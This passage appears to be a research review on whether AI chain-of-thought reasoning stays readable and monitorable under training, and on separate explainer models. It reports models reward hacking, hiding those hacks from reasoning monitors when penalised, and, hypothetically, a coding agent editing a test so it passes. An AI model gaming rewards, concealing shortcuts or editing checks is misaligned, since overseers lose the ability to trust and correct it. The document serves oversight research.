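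Qwen was the exception, with reward-trained runs that were about as readable to outsiders as the supervised ones and much more readable to one another. Before training, Qwen could already solve many of the problems, but it kept writing after it answered and invented new questions. The grader scored only the last answer, which was right 20% of the time. In another 41% of cases, an earlier answer was right. Learning to stop after answering accounts for about two-thirds of Qwen's improvement.

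Sullivan and Koller had predicted this pattern. They think drift is a side effect of discovering new behaviour, so it should appear when a task is new to the model and not when reward only brings out something the model can already do. This explanation fits all three models, but three are too few to confirm it. Qwen was also the largest and by far the most accurate, and either difference could have affected the result.

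There are other reasons to doubt that Llama and Gemma had developed private languages. Supervised runs share a style because they all imitate the same human solutions, while reward-trained runs have no such target. The reading test also favors working that reveals its answer early. Working in clear English would score badly if the decisive calculation came in the last line, or if it depended on a detail of the problem that the reader never saw. And the readers had at most about 1 billion parameters, so a larger model or a person might have followed text that they could not.

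One reward-trained Llama run confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Sullivan and Koller treat this as a change in what the words refer to, but at 23% accuracy, the confusion could also be an ordinary mistake. A change in meaning would be more plausible if the model used the phrase the same way on other problems and still got them right. Sullivan and Koller note that none of their models became as unintelligible as the GPT-5 excerpt, and they plan to test more datasets.

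### Fewer confessions, more shortcuts

A chain of thought may be easy to read and still not show what the model did. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the written reasoning.

During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so a developer who tracked only hacking-related terms would have wrongly thought the problem was declining.

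If the number of hacks had risen in step with those features, from 100 to 126, the model would have mentioned 89 of the 100 at the start and 80 of the 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while the words that might have revealed them became rarer.

In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

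This is a different failure from drift under answer-only reward. When the grader ignores the working, the model has no incentive to be clear, but it also gains nothing by concealing a shortcut. A grader that reads the working and penalises shortcuts gives the model a reason to conceal them. DeepSeek's language reward is an intermediate case because it scores the working, but for the language the model writes in and not for whether the model admits to anything.

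Developers can also put training pressure on a model's written reasoning by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a forum post, describes several such incidents at Anthropic. It warns that these accidents can mislead developers about how a model behaves, and that later models may inherit the problem if they learn from its reasoning. According to *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, though, earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning harder to monitor.

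Even without a penalty, readable reasoning only partly shows which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measure a step's importance by how much it changes the model's chance of success. A step that raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 90% is worth 0.3. They trained another model to recognise important steps from the text. It improved a great deal on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but on correct solutions it remained far from the best possible score. An overseer may therefore understand every line of a correct solution and still misjudge which lines the answer depended on.

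### Free reasoning with a separate explanation

Developers could stop trying to keep the reasoning readable and train a separate explanation instead. In February 2025, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* raised the open question of whether a model that could think in any language, or in code, and translate before showing its output would perform better without becoming less usable. With this approach, people lose a chain of thought they can inspect. Kim and Lee's solver and translator later followed this plan for maths problems, with almost no loss of accuracy in translation.

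A translated version may be enough for a proof, because a proof is valid or invalid however the model reached it, and a person or a verifier can check the translation by itself. It is less satisfactory when the overseer wants to know what the model did. For example, if a coding agent makes a failing test pass by editing the test, a separate explanation could describe the finished program accurately without mentioning the edit.

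The explainer also has to understand the reasoning. If Sullivan and Koller are right that training runs from the same starting point drift in different directions, a second copy of the base model might not be able to read the solver's notes. Rewarding the explainer for convincing a judge would not teach it to read them, because it could invent a plausible route to the answer. A co-trained judge and explainer could then develop their own conventions, no longer constrained by the original reasoning.

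Training pressure on a model's explanation can also affect its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this happens when a monitor scores only the model's output. First, a model that learns to produce safe-looking output may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Second, because each word depends on the words before it, safe-looking reasoning makes safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper offers a mitigation for each. Giving the explainer its own parameters and keeping its reward from reaching the solver should also prevent both effects. Kim and Lee's design is close to this, since they finished training the solver before they trained the translator.

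Developers would still have to test whether the explanations match the reasoning. They could give the solver a leaked answer key on some problems, record how often it uses the key, and count how many explanations mention this. They could also alter a step in the free reasoning. If the solver's answer changes but the explanation still describes the original steps, the explainer isn't using the reasoning it is supposed to translate.
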